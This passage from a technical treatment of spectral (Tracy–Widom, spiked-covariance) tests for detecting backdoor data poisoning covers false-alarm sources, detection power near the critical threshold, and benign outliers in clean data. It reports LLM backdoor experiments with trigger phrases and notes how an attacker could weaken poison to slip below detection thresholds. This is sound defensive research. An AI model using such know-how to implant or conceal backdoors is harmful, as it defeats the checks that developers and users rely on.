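If the weights r have density a(1 − r)^(a−1) between 0 and 1, the average of r²/(1 − r)² is 2/((a − 1)(a − 2)). With p/n = 0.1, the spectral density stops vanishing like a square root at the edge only if a is above 6, which means that very few examples can have weights near the maximum.

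Feature variances are more likely to cause this problem. Transposing the data table leaves its non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, up to a common factor, and turns feature variances into weights. The left side of the condition becomes n/p, which is 10 in the running example, so any a above about 2.2 is enough. With many examples per feature, the sample eigenvalues stay close to the population eigenvalues and thin out in the same way.

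In that case the Weibull law would not give the false-alarm rate, because it applies when the weights are redrawn for each data set, whereas the covariance of the features stays fixed. The largest population eigenvalue lies above the critical threshold set by the others and behaves like a spike. A defender who relied on the Tracy–Widom law would misjudge how much the corresponding sample eigenvalue fluctuates.

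### Examples of unequal length

Universality allows the entries to be non-Gaussian but requires them to be independent, at least after a linear transformation. This condition commonly fails when some examples are larger than others in all their features at once, as happens if a network responds more strongly to high-contrast images. Statisticians model such data by multiplying each example by its own random factor. Elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate Student's t, have this form.

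Let r be the square of this factor, scaled to average 1. When r has no upper limit, a few long examples can determine the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves that λ₁ divided by the largest r converges to p/n times the average feature variance. λ₁ therefore follows the law of the largest of n independent draws of r. This is a Fréchet law if the tail of r falls like a power, and typically a Gumbel law if it falls exponentially. In both cases λ₁ grows without limit, so the test can detect a real spike only if the spike grows too.

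A single long example can create an outlier eigenvalue even at moderate sizes. If its squared length is rp, it adds about rp/n to the sample variance along its own direction. In otherwise white data, this can create an outlier when r exceeds 1 + 1/√c. That limit is 4.2 in the running example, so one example slightly more than twice the usual length can create one. Gaussian examples of this dimension, by comparison, vary in length by only about 3%.

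Whether the features share the random factor matters more than the shape of each feature's distribution. For example, if the 500 features are independent and each follows Student's t with ten degrees of freedom, κ is 1 and the largest eigenvalue shifts by only 0.15 scales. If they follow the multivariate version instead, each feature has the same distribution as before, but about 15 of the 5,000 examples have r above 4.2, so the Tracy–Widom threshold is useless. The Fréchet law is also inaccurate at this size, because p/n times the largest r is usually still below the bulk edge.

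Wen and Zhou (2019), in *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue of high-dimensional covariance matrices*, proved that the Tracy–Widom law holds for a wide class of elliptical distributions. This does not contradict the extreme-value laws because, as Ding and colleagues point out, earlier results of this kind required the random factor to be almost constant.

When r is bounded, long examples cause less dramatic errors, but the errors can still be large. For white features and weights r, the edge formula of Bocchi and colleagues becomes

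b = the minimum of [average of r/(1 − ru)] + c/u over u between 0 and 1/r_max.

If r is 0.8 for half the examples and 1.2 for the other half, their lengths differ from the average by about 10%. The edge rises by three scales to 1.754, and a nominal 1% test raises a false alarm on roughly 40% of clean classes. Heavy-tailed entries also make the squared lengths of the examples more variable, so a positive fourth cumulant shifts the edge in the same way, but much less.

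The edge also varies between data sets, because each contains a different sample of lengths. Ding and colleagues show that when the distribution of r does not taper off too gradually towards its maximum, the largest eigenvalue is the edge plus a Tracy–Widom part of order n^(−2/3) and a normal part of order n^(−1/2). With the same spread of lengths, the normal part has a standard deviation of about 0.005 in the running example, or 0.7 scales. The normal part dominates as n grows, unless the spread of lengths shrinks too. If the distribution tapers off more gradually, the limit is either normal or Weibull, depending on p/n.

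Dividing each centred example by its length removes the common factor. This only slightly reduces the power to detect the poison in the running example, because the poison hardly changes the length of the data points it alters.

### Duplicates and correlated examples

Training sets often contain the same image more than once, or several crops of one photograph. An example that appears k times contributes the same amount to the covariance matrix as one example with r = k. In the running example, five copies of a single image would raise the largest eigenvalue to about 1.750, just above the 1% threshold, even if the other 4,995 examples were white noise.

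Weaker dependence has a similar effect when it is widespread. Suppose the examples come in pairs, and corresponding features have correlation ρ within a pair. The sum and difference of the two examples, each divided by √2, are independent, have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and together contribute the same to the covariance matrix as the original pair. A correlation of 0.2 therefore moves the edge to 1.754, as in the example with unequal lengths.

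The best-known correction comes from genetics. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, used the Tracy–Widom law to test whether a group of people contains genetically distinct subgroups. Their data record how many copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) each person carries at each of thousands of positions in the genome, called markers. The covariance matrix has one row per person, so people correspond to features and markers to examples. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together (linkage disequilibrium), so the examples are not independent.

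Patterson and colleagues replace n by an effective number n′, estimated from the eigenvalues themselves. If p is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, then

n′ = (p + 2)(Σλᵢ)² / (p Σλᵢ² − (Σλᵢ)²).

The denominator measures how widely the eigenvalues spread. For white noise, their variance divided by their squared mean is about p/n, so a wider spread implies a smaller n. The derivation finds the Gaussian noise table whose expected first and second moments match those of the observed eigenvalues. The test then uses n′ in Johnstone's centre and scale.

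Patterson and colleagues simulated unrelated people with independent markers, running 1,000 simulations at each of two sizes (100 people with 5,000 markers and 200 with 50,000). The statistic followed the Tracy–Widom law closely at both sizes. Since the entries take only three values, this is also evidence for universality. But they called the fit "hopelessly poor" when the simulated markers came in blocks of identical copies, with probability 2^(−L) of a block of length L, even though their test already used n′.

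The edge formula with weights suggests why. For 100 people and 5,000 markers in such blocks, n′ is about 1,670, which gives an edge of 1.55. The true edge is about 1.58, two scales higher, because the few longest blocks affect the largest eigenvalue much more than they affect the average spread. The next table gives the same comparison for clean classes of the running example's size. Where two values appear, each applies to half of the features or examples.

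| Clean class | True edge | n′ | Edge implied by n′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1.732 | 5,000 | 1.732 |
| Feature variances 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.780 | 4,550 | 1.773 |
| Feature variances 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.280 | 1,430 | 2.533 |
| Squared lengths 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.754 | 4,810 | 1.749 |
| Every image twice | 2.094 | 2,500 | 2.094 |
| Half the distinct images once, half three times | 2.285 | 2,000 | 2.250 |

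The correction is exact when every image appears equally often. It also removes most of the error from small differences in variance or length, although it was not designed for them. It sets the threshold too high when feature variances differ greatly, so the test would miss real spikes, and too low by more than two scales when some images are duplicated more than others.

Real structure also lowers n′, because a spike affects the formula in the same way as dependence between examples. In the running example, a natural subgroup with h = 5.7 would reduce n′ to about 3,070 and raise the implied edge to 1.99. The defender would then miss the poison's eigenvalue, near 1.76, unless they set the subgroup's eigenvalue aside before estimating n′.

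For strongly linked markers, Patterson and colleagues also recommend using linear regression to predict each marker from the one or few before it, then analysing the residuals. This restored a good fit in the simulation with blocks, even when the regression used only one preceding marker, and made little difference when the markers were independent. For very dense data sets, they advise first removing one marker from every tightly linked pair.

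Later work found the test less reliable. *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets* (Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues, 2011) simulated one population without subgroups and drew samples of 10 to 200 people. The statistic fitted the Tracy–Widom law well only for samples of 70 people. The simulation placed hundreds of markers on each chromosome, so linkage may explain why the results differ from those for independent markers. *An Eigenvalue Ratio Approach to Inferring Population Structure* (2021) calls the effective number an ad hoc device that might not perform well for sequencing data, where markers far outnumber people.

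Patterson and colleagues report that their test failed on data from African Americans, whose genomes contain long blocks inherited from one ancestral population. It found dozens of statistically significant directions that they did not believe had any genetic meaning, so its false-alarm rate was badly wrong. The leading eigenvector was still informative, since its correlation with each person's estimated European ancestry was 0.995.

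The regression step does not carry over directly to images, which have no natural order for predicting one from the last, but removing near-duplicates does. A defender can search for pairs of examples whose centred feature vectors are unusually similar and keep one from each pair. In white noise with 500 features, the correlation between two examples has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so copies and close crops stand out. A shared shift of length 3 adds only about 0.02 to the correlation between two poisoned examples, so removing near-duplicates would leave this kind of poison in place for the test to detect.

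## How strong a spike must be to be detected

A test with the right false-alarm rate can still miss poison, because a weak spike barely moves the largest eigenvalue. In the large-size limit, the power of the test jumps at the critical strength √c, from the false-alarm rate below it to 1 above it. In data sets of realistic size, the power rises gradually. In the running example, a 5% test detects a spike of the critical strength, 0.316, in about 23% of data sets, and a spike of strength about 0.45 in 95%. These figures and the calculations below assume white Gaussian noise of known variance unless otherwise stated.

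### The critical window

An outlier eigenvalue starts out very close to the bulk. Subtracting the bulk edge from the outlier's limiting position gives

(1 + h)(1 + c/h) − (1 + √c)² = (h − √c)² / h.

The outlier's distance from the edge grows with the square of the spike's excess strength, h − √c. In the running example, a spike 10% above the critical strength has a limiting eigenvalue only 0.0029 above the edge, or 0.4 Tracy–Widom scales, while the largest noise eigenvalue has a standard deviation of 1.27 scales. For the outlier to lie one scale above the edge, (h − √c)² must be of order n^(−2/3), so h − √c must be of order n^(−1/3). The range of strengths within that distance of √c is called the critical window.

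Baik and colleagues worked out how the largest eigenvalue behaves in and around the window for complex-valued data. When the spike is well below √c, the largest eigenvalue follows the Tracy–Widom law, just as it does for pure noise. When the spike is well above √c, the eigenvalue is normally distributed around the outlier's position, with a standard deviation of order n^(−1/2). Inside the window, it fluctuates on the Tracy–Widom scale, but its distribution shifts from Tracy–Widom towards normal as the spike gets stronger. Baik and colleagues conjectured that real-valued data behave the same way, but with different distributions. Bloemendal and Virág proved this for a single spike in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) and extended the result to several spikes in *Limits of spiked random matrices II* (2011).

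Their theorem also gives a convenient unit for the distance from the critical strength. Define

Θ = m (h/√c − 1), where m = (1/√n + 1/√p)^(−2/3).

In the limit, the distribution of the largest eigenvalue, measured from the edge in Tracy–Widom scales, then depends only on Θ. In the running example m is 6.61, so Θ is about 20.9 · (h − 0.316). Θ is −6.6 for pure noise and 0 for a spike at the critical strength, and it rises by 1 each time the strength increases by 15% of the critical value.

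The window shrinks slowly as data sets grow. If p/n stays fixed, halving the window takes eight times as many examples and eight times as many features. Collecting more examples with the same 500 features lowers the critical strength but hardly narrows the window relative to that strength, because m cannot exceed 7.9, the cube root of p.

### From Tracy–Widom to Gaussian

The proof by Bloemendal and Virág shows how one distribution turns into the other. They start from the small random matrix of Dumitriu and Edelman, here called W, which has the same singular values as the data table. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are therefore n times those of the covariance matrix. A spike changes a single entry of W, in the top left corner. As n and p grow, the part of WᵀW that determines the largest eigenvalues behaves like a differential operator on the half-line x ≥ 0. The scaled largest eigenvalue is then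 minus the smallest possible value of

∫ [ f′(x)² + x f(x)² ] dx − Θ f(0)² + 2 ∫ f(x)² dB(x)

over all functions f for which the integral of f² is 1. Here B is a Brownian motion, which supplies the randomness, and the spike appears only in the term with f(0).

When Θ is very negative, that term heavily penalises any function that is not close to zero at x = 0. The best f is therefore almost zero there, whatever the exact value of Θ, and the result is the Tracy–Widom law. When Θ is large and positive, the same term favours functions concentrated near x = 0. A good choice is f(x) = √(2Θ) · e^(−Θx). For this f, the first term contributes Θ², the boundary term −2Θ², and the term with x only 1/(2Θ). The random term is normal with mean 0 and variance 4Θ. The scaled largest eigenvalue is therefore approximately normal, with mean Θ² and variance 4Θ. The mean agrees with the quadratic formula for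 the outlier's distance from the edge. Inside the window neither effect dominates, so neither approximation is accurate.

Bykhovskaya and colleagues call the scaled largest eigenvalue T(Θ), the transition process, and define it in another way. Let a₁ > a₂ > … be the largest eigenvalues of pure noise, measured from the edge in Tracy–Widom scales. The spike's direction has some random component along each noise eigenvector, and independent standard normal variables ξ₁, ξ₂, … represent these components. T(Θ) is the solution w > a₁ of the equation

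Σ ξⱼ² / (w − aⱼ) − (2/π)√(−x) = −Θ,

where the sum runs over the aⱼ above x, and x goes to −∞. (The subtracted term keeps the sum finite.) As w increases from a₁, the left side falls steadily from +∞ to −∞, so there is exactly one solution. It always lies above a₁, so even a very weak spike pushes the largest eigenvalue up a little, by about 1/|Θ| scales on average.

This definition applies to four models, including the factor model that describes a poisoned class. T(Θ) has no simple formula, so its quantiles were tabulated from a million simulations. A few rows follow, with the matching spike strengths in the running example.

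| Θ | Spike strength h | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy–Widom limit | none | −3.18 | −1.27 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 0.17 | −2.89 | −0.96 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.32 | −2.25 | −0.08 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −1.53 | 1.18 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 4.09 | 9.09 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.70 | 9.04 | 15.02 |

At Θ = 3, the normal approximation gives outer quantiles of 3.3 and 14.7, which is already fairly close. At Θ = 0, it fails because its variance is zero.

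### The power of the 5% test

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the largest eigenvalue is more than 0.98 scales above the centre. To leading order, its power is therefore the probability that T(Θ) exceeds 0.98. The median of T(Θ) passes 0.98 at Θ = 0.88, so the power reaches 50% at a spike strength of about 0.36. The 5% quantile passes 0.98 at Θ = 2.3, so the power reaches 95% at a strength of about 0.43. When 5% of the data is poisoned, the shift must be 3.0 noise standard deviations long for 95% power, compared with 2.6 for the critical strength.

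This calculation is slightly optimistic. It puts the outlier (h − √c)²/√c above the edge, but the true distance is (h − √c)²/h. At a strength of h = 0.43, the leading-order distance is 36% too large. Bykhovskaya and colleagues give a formula that corrects the outlier's position and spread and adds a small shift of order 1/p. Combining that formula with interpolation between their quantiles gives the following power curve for the running example.

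| Spike strength h | Length of δ at 5% poison | Power of the 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 0.316 (critical) | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.36 | 2.8 | 45% |
| 0.40 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 0.43 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 3.1 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | over 99% |

The detection curve rises gradually with h, but a small change in the attack can greatly change the chance of detection. With 250 poisoned examples, shortening the shift from 3.0 to 2.6 lowers that chance from about 90% to 23%. Keeping the shift at 3 and poisoning 180 examples instead of 250 has the same effect. An attacker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can therefore avoid detection by modestly weakening the poison, provided it still implants the backdoor. A stricter false-alarm rate moves the whole curve to the right.

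Larger data sets make the curve steeper. With 40,000 examples and 4,000 features, the critical strength is still 0.316, but the leading-order calculation gives 95% power at 0.37 instead of 0.43.

An alarm inside the window gives little information about which examples to remove. In *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition*, Bao and Wang (2020) showed that the leading eigenvector of a complex N × N noise matrix with a critical spike has a squared overlap of order N^(−1/3) with the spike's true direction, compared with 1/N when there is no spike. For N = 500 these powers are 0.13 and 0.002, so the eigenvector contains some information about the spike but points mostly in other directions. They expect similar behaviour for complex covariance matrices and describe the real-valued case as harder. The poison in the running example is slightly stronger than a critical spike,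 and the limiting formula gives a squared overlap of 0.37, or an angle of about 53 degrees between the eigenvector and the poison's direction.

### Confidence intervals for spike strength

A defender may also want to know how strong the spike is. The usual estimate solves (1 + h)(1 + c/h) = λ₁ for h, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, with the standard error taken from the normal approximation. This interval fails when λ₁ is near the edge. The outlier's position hardly changes with h when h is close to √c, so a small error in λ₁ becomes a large error in h. As λ₁ approaches the edge, the calculated width grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the distance to the edge raised to the power −1/4. In simulations by Bykhovskaya and colleagues, the true uncertainty did not grow in this way.

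Their own method uses T(Θ) instead of the normal approximation. For each possible strength h, they find the range that contains the largest eigenvalue with 95% probability. The confidence interval consists of every h whose range includes the observed eigenvalue. Its coverage tends to 95% for weak, critical and strong spikes. The running example gives the following 95% intervals.

| Largest eigenvalue | Interval from T(Θ) | Interval from the normal approximation |
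|---|---|---|
| 1.733 | 0 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| 1.740 | 0 to 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| 1.750 | 0.29 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| 1.761 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| 1.800 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

At 1.733, almost exactly on the bulk edge, the normal approximation excludes zero, although pure noise exceeds this value in about one sample in seven. From 1.750 upwards the two methods nearly agree. (An eigenvalue of 1.740 just sets off the 5% alarm, but the interval still includes zero because it allows for errors in both directions.)

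A defender learns more from the interval than from the alarm. An eigenvalue of 1.740 is compatible with no spike. At 1.750 the interval excludes zero but includes the critical strength, so a spike is probably present, though its direction may be almost impossible to recover. At 1.761, the limiting eigenvalue of the poison in the running example, the whole interval lies above the critical strength. If the defender knew that the shift had length 3, this interval would correspond to about 200 to 300 poisoned examples.

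Bykhovskaya and her co-authors applied the method to the growth of industrial production in 117 sectors of the US economy over 139 quarters. Four eigenvalues lay above the edge of 3.68. The smallest of them, 3.75, gave an interval for the signal strength from 0 to 2.02, so it could be noise. The intervals from two versions of the normal approximation, 0.48 to 1.96 and 0.93 to 1.99, both exclude zero, and the second lies entirely above the critical strength of 0.92. The signal strengths for the other three eigenvalues were clearly above the critical strength, although a widely used information criterion from econometrics detected only one or two of these signals, depending on the version.

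The accuracy of the intervals depends on the noise model. For weekly returns on 92 stocks, the Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the bulk only when Bykhovskaya and colleagues changed the ratio of stocks to weeks from the true 0.18 to 0.4, possibly because the returns were correlated over time. Their simulations of 100 × 100 symmetric matrices with non-Gaussian noise suggest that the intervals remain accurate if the signal is spread over many coordinates. When the signal was in a single coordinate, the errors were larger, mainly for strong signals. A defender can get the same intervals without the formulas by simulating data sets of the right size over a grid of spike strengths. One spike per simulation is enough, because each outlier's distribution depends only on the strength of its own spike, as long as the strengths are distinct and at most one is near the critical value.

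### A fixed number of poisoned examples

So far the poisoned fraction has been 5%. An attacker may instead control a fixed number of examples, k, while the defender collects more and more clean data. The spike strength is then about k|δ|²/n. Setting it equal to the critical strength √(p/n) gives the squared shift at which the poison reaches the threshold:

|δ|² ≈ √(pn) / k.

More data helps the attacker on balance, because the critical strength falls only as 1/√n while the poisoned fraction falls as 1/n. With 500 features and 250 poisoned examples, the formula (including the factor 1 − k/n) gives the following shifts.

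| Examples n | Poisoned share | Critical strength | Length of δ at the critical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.316 | 2.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.032 | 8.0 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.010 | 14.1 |

In the running example, the poison (250 examples with a shift of 3) drops below the critical strength once the class contains more than about 9,600 examples. With k = 1, the formula becomes |δ|² = √(pn), which is also the threshold at which a single huge entry creates an outlier.

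This matters because a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to attack a language model. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data instead, h would stay the same as n grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

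The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

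Together with the formula for the critical shift, these results imply that if the features and the shift stay the same, a hundredfold increase in clean data leaves the attack just as effective but reduces the spike to a tenth of its former size relative to the critical strength. The features may well change, however. Souly and colleagues did not examine the models' representations, and a larger model might separate triggered text from clean text more widely. Documents full of gibberish might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

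The critical shift also depends on the number of features, p. Dividing the formula by p gives |δ|²/p ≈ √(n/p)/k. A typical clean example has a squared length of about p, so if n and p grow in proportion, the critical shift stays the same fraction of an example's length. Whether poison is harder to detect in larger models depends on how the actual shift grows with the width of the representation, which the experiments do not settle.

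Splitting the data can help a defender only if it concentrates the poison in some of the parts. The ratio of the spike strength to the critical strength is k|δ|²/√(pn). Dividing the examples at random into ten parts reduces both k and n tenfold in each part, which lowers the ratio by a factor of 3.2. If all the poison comes from one source that supplied a tenth of the data, testing that source alone raises the ratio by the same factor.

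### Evidence below the critical strength

When a spike is weaker than √c, the largest eigenvalue carries almost no information about it in the limit, but the spectrum as a whole remains informative. In *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) calculated the best power that any eigenvalue-based test can achieve. They call the common description of √c as an "impossibility threshold" overly pessimistic.

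The best test for a particular strength h compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with a spike of that strength and without one. When h is below √c and the noise variance is known, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is approximately

½ ln(1 − h²/c) − ½ [ Σ ln(z − λⱼ) − its Marchenko–Pastur value ], with z = (1 + h)(1 + c/h).

The formula for z also gives the position of an outlier, but a spike this weak produces no eigenvalue there. The sum instead measures how close all the eigenvalues lie to z. A spike pushes them up slightly, mostly by less than the spacing between them, and the sum combines these small shifts.

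The log likelihood ratio has an approximately normal distribution with variance −½ ln(1 − h²/c), both with and without the spike. The spike raises its mean by an amount equal to the variance, so in units of the standard deviation the mean rises by the square root of the variance. The best possible power of a 5% test is therefore

1 − Φ( 1.645 − √(−½ ln(1 − h²/c)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the noise variance is unknown, ln(1 − h²/c) + h²/c replaces the logarithm, which lowers the power.

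Onatski and colleagues also give the power of simpler tests. John's 1971 test measures how widely the eigenvalues spread around their average λ̄. It computes U = (1/p) Σ (λⱼ/λ̄ − 1)² and, for a 5% false-alarm rate, raises an alarm when ½(nU − p − 1) exceeds 1.645. The next table compares the tests at two spike strengths. Every row is a large-size limit except the second, which uses T(Θ) at the size of the running example.

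| 5% test | Power at 50% of √c | Power at 90% of √c |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, in the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Largest eigenvalue, running example | 6% | 14% |
| John's test | 6% | 11% |
| Best eigenvalue test, variance unknown | 7% | 16% |
| Best eigenvalue test, variance known | 10% | 23% |

At 90% of the critical strength √c, the largest eigenvalue is more useful than the asymptotic limit suggests, because at this size a spike of that strength is well inside the critical window. Even the best test is weak there, and its limiting power reaches 50% only at 99.8% of the critical strength. Onatski and colleagues prove that below √c no eigenvalue test can make both false alarms and misses vanish as the data grow. The spike's strength h need not be known in advance, since a test that maximises the likelihood ratio over all strengths below √c comes close to the best possible power.

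The extra power makes John's test much less robust for detecting poison. A spike below the critical strength raises John's statistic by at most half a standard deviation. In the running example, feature variances 1.4% above or below their average also raise it by half a standard deviation, as does a fourth cumulant of 1. Variances 10% above or below their average raise it by 25 standard deviations. The features of a trained network are very unlikely to be white noise to within 1%, so a defender could not attribute such a small change in the bulk to poison.

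Knowledge about the spike's direction can help much more. Onatski and colleagues studied tests that use only the eigenvalues, which contain no information about direction. In *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, El Alaoui and Jordan (2018) analysed the likelihood ratio of the whole data table when the spike has a known structure, such as being sparse (mostly zeros). They found the same kind of normal limit below the critical strength, but in general not all the way up to it. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018), which studies symmetric noise matrices, reports an earlier proof that some sparse spikes can be detected with near certainty below the critical strength.

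The gain can be large when the poison shifts only one of the 500 features, even if the defender does not know which. The sample variance of a single feature has a standard error of 0.02, and flagging any variance above about 1.075 gives a combined false-alarm rate of 5% across all 500 features. This test catches a spike of strength 0.11, only a third of the critical value, about 95% of the time. The largest-eigenvalue test would almost always miss this spike, because its threshold has to allow for noise in every direction.

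### When no eigenvalue stands out

When a spectrum has no outliers, T(Θ) gives an upper limit on the spike strength. Suppose the largest eigenvalue in the running example is 1.723, the average for pure noise. A spike stronger than about 0.40 would produce a largest eigenvalue this low in less than 2.5% of data sets, so the defender can rule out such a spike with reasonable confidence. A spike of 0.35 remains possible, even though it is above the critical strength.

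The same limit is compatible with 250 poisoned examples shifted by 2.9, 50 shifted by 6.4, or 10 shifted by 14. The ten would be easy to find by their length, because a shift of 14 adds about 200 to an example's squared length, which is more than six standard deviations of squared length among clean examples. A shift of 6.4 adds only 1.3 standard deviations, so most of the 50 would be hard to distinguish from clean examples this way.

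A backdoor can succeed even when its spike strength is low, because the strength measures how much variance the poison adds to the features, while the attack's success depends on what the network has learned to do when the trigger appears. A defender who finds no outlier can report an upper limit on h, along with the noise model used to derive it, but should not report that the class is clean.

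## Outliers in data without poison

An outlier does not show that a class contains poison, because a Tracy–Widom threshold limits the false-alarm rate only for white noise. Clean training data are not white noise, and in real measurements the largest eigenvalue of a clean class is dozens of Tracy–Widom scales above the second largest.

### The step from outlier to poison

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, gives the usual argument that a trigger creates a dominant direction in the covariance matrix. This argument runs from poison to outlier. A defender who has just seen an alarm has to reason from outlier to poison, which takes three premises:

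1. The largest eigenvalue lies above a level that white noise rarely reaches.
2. A clean class would rarely reach that level either.
3. The class is either clean or poisoned.

The Tracy–Widom law supports the first premise, and the third is true by definition. The claim that a clean class would stay below the threshold is the weak point, because the calculation of the threshold does not involve clean data.

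A test therefore has different false-alarm rates under the two null hypotheses. Under the noise null, where the class is white noise, a 1% test raises a false alarm 1% of the time. Under the clean null, where the only assumption is that nobody has tampered with the class, the rate depends on the distribution of the clean data. In the earlier example with feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1, it is over 99%.

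### Clean birds and clean cats

Tran and colleagues published numbers that can be used to test the weak premise. For two CIFAR-10 classes, they list the three largest singular values of the network's representations, with and without poison. The last column below gives Onatski's ratio R(1), which is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues divided by the next gap.

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third | R(1) |
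|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 | 0.6 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 | 6.4 |
| Clean cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 | 9.7 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 | 11.0 |

(The original table labels the clean cats "Cats + cars", evidently a slip, since the row has no entry for the shift that poison causes in the mean.)

Tran and colleagues describe the matrix behind these numbers in two ways. In their text, it is the centred matrix of representations, so the numbers are singular values and must be squared and divided by n to give the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In their caption, it is the covariance matrix itself, so the numbers are already eigenvalues.

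The rest of the table supports the text. Adding the poison moved the class mean by 6.2 for birds and 7.3 for cats. Suppose 500 poisoned images joined 5,000 clean ones, as in one of the paper's plots. The poison is then one eleventh of the class, so its mean lies about 68 from the clean mean for birds and 81 for cats. The formula ε(1 − ε)|δ|² gives an added variance of 384 for birds and 539 for cats. Multiplying by 5,500 images and taking the square root gives singular values of about 1,450 and 1,720. The observed values, 1,613 and 1,884, are a little higher, as expected, because the images also vary within each group. If the numbers were eigenvalues, the poison would have raised the largest one for cats by 867 while adding a variance of only 539.

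The clean classes fail a test for white noise whether the text or the caption is right. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a later spectral defence, uses 4,096 features to represent a CIFAR-10 image. For 5,000 images with that many features, the Tracy–Widom scale is 0.23% of the bulk edge. The largest eigenvalue for clean birds exceeds the second by 14.5% (about 63 scales) if the text is right and by 7.0% (about 30 scales) if the caption is. For clean cats, the gap is about 131 or 61 scales, compared with an average of 2.0 in white noise.

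Assuming a different noise level does not make the bird eigenvalues fit white noise. A level high enough to put the largest eigenvalue at the edge would leave the second almost 30 scales below the edge, which is even less likely under white noise. For the largest eigenvalue to pass the usual test after division by the average, a typical bird image would have to lie about 565 from the class mean, whose length is only 79.

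Onatski's ratio does not separate the clean classes from the poisoned ones either. It is higher for clean cats than for poisoned birds, so any cutoff that flags the poisoned birds would also flag the clean cats. Clean birds have a low ratio only because their second eigenvalue is also well above the third.

For birds, the second and third values with poison are 1,207 and 1,130, close to the first and second values without it, 1,194 and 1,116. For cats, the corresponding values are 1,031 and 914 with poison and 1,017 and 892 without it. The poison seems to have added one eigenvalue above a spectrum that already had outliers.

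### Groups within the data

The simplest source of benign outliers is a difference between group means. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, split the covariance of data with k classes into the scatter within classes and the scatter between class means. The scatter between means spans at most k directions, so they expect up to k outlier eigenvalues (k − 1 if the class means are measured from the overall mean).

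A detector that examines one class at a time avoids these outliers, but subclasses can create others. Suppose a class in the running example consists of ten equally common types, with the means of any two types 3 apart. The differences between types then create nine spikes, each of strength 3²/(2 × 10) = 0.45. The poison, whose mean also lies 3 from the clean mean, creates a spike of strength 0.43, slightly weaker than each of the nine natural ones.

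Granziol and Flynn argue that, in linear regression, targeted poison should add no outliers to the covariance matrix of the inputs, because few examples carry the trigger and it changes them little compared with the distances between class means. This shows that poison will barely affect the existing outliers, but it could still add a new one. A shift in a separate direction has to be large relative to the noise, not the class means, and it produces an outlier once its strength exceeds √c. Their argument does fit the observation by Tran and colleagues that the poison was not detectable in raw pixels. Granziol and Flynn prefer to look for poison in the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the input, which changed much more in logistic regression on handwritten digits.

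### Features learned in training

Training also creates outliers. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) followed the singular values of weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. At the start, the weights were random and no singular value lay beyond the Tracy–Widom edge. After 200 batches of training data, more values lay near the edge than the noise law predicted. After 400, a persistent group of large values lay outside the bulk. Olsen and colleagues interpret these values as learned features.

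Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, counted outlying singular values in image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Their Tracy–Widom threshold had a 10% false-alarm rate, so a layer of random weights would have a one-in-ten chance of producing any outliers. Every trained layer they list had at least ten. One layer with 1,024 singular values had about 50 outliers after training on MNIST (handwritten digits). After training on CIFAR-10, a harder task, it had 226 or 260, depending on how they estimated the noise.

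A model's weights shape the data that a spectral detector examines. A layer with a few large singular values stretches its inputs along a few directions, so the features it produces vary more along those directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly notes that the covariance of a trained model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input, rarely follows the pure Marchenko–Pastur law.

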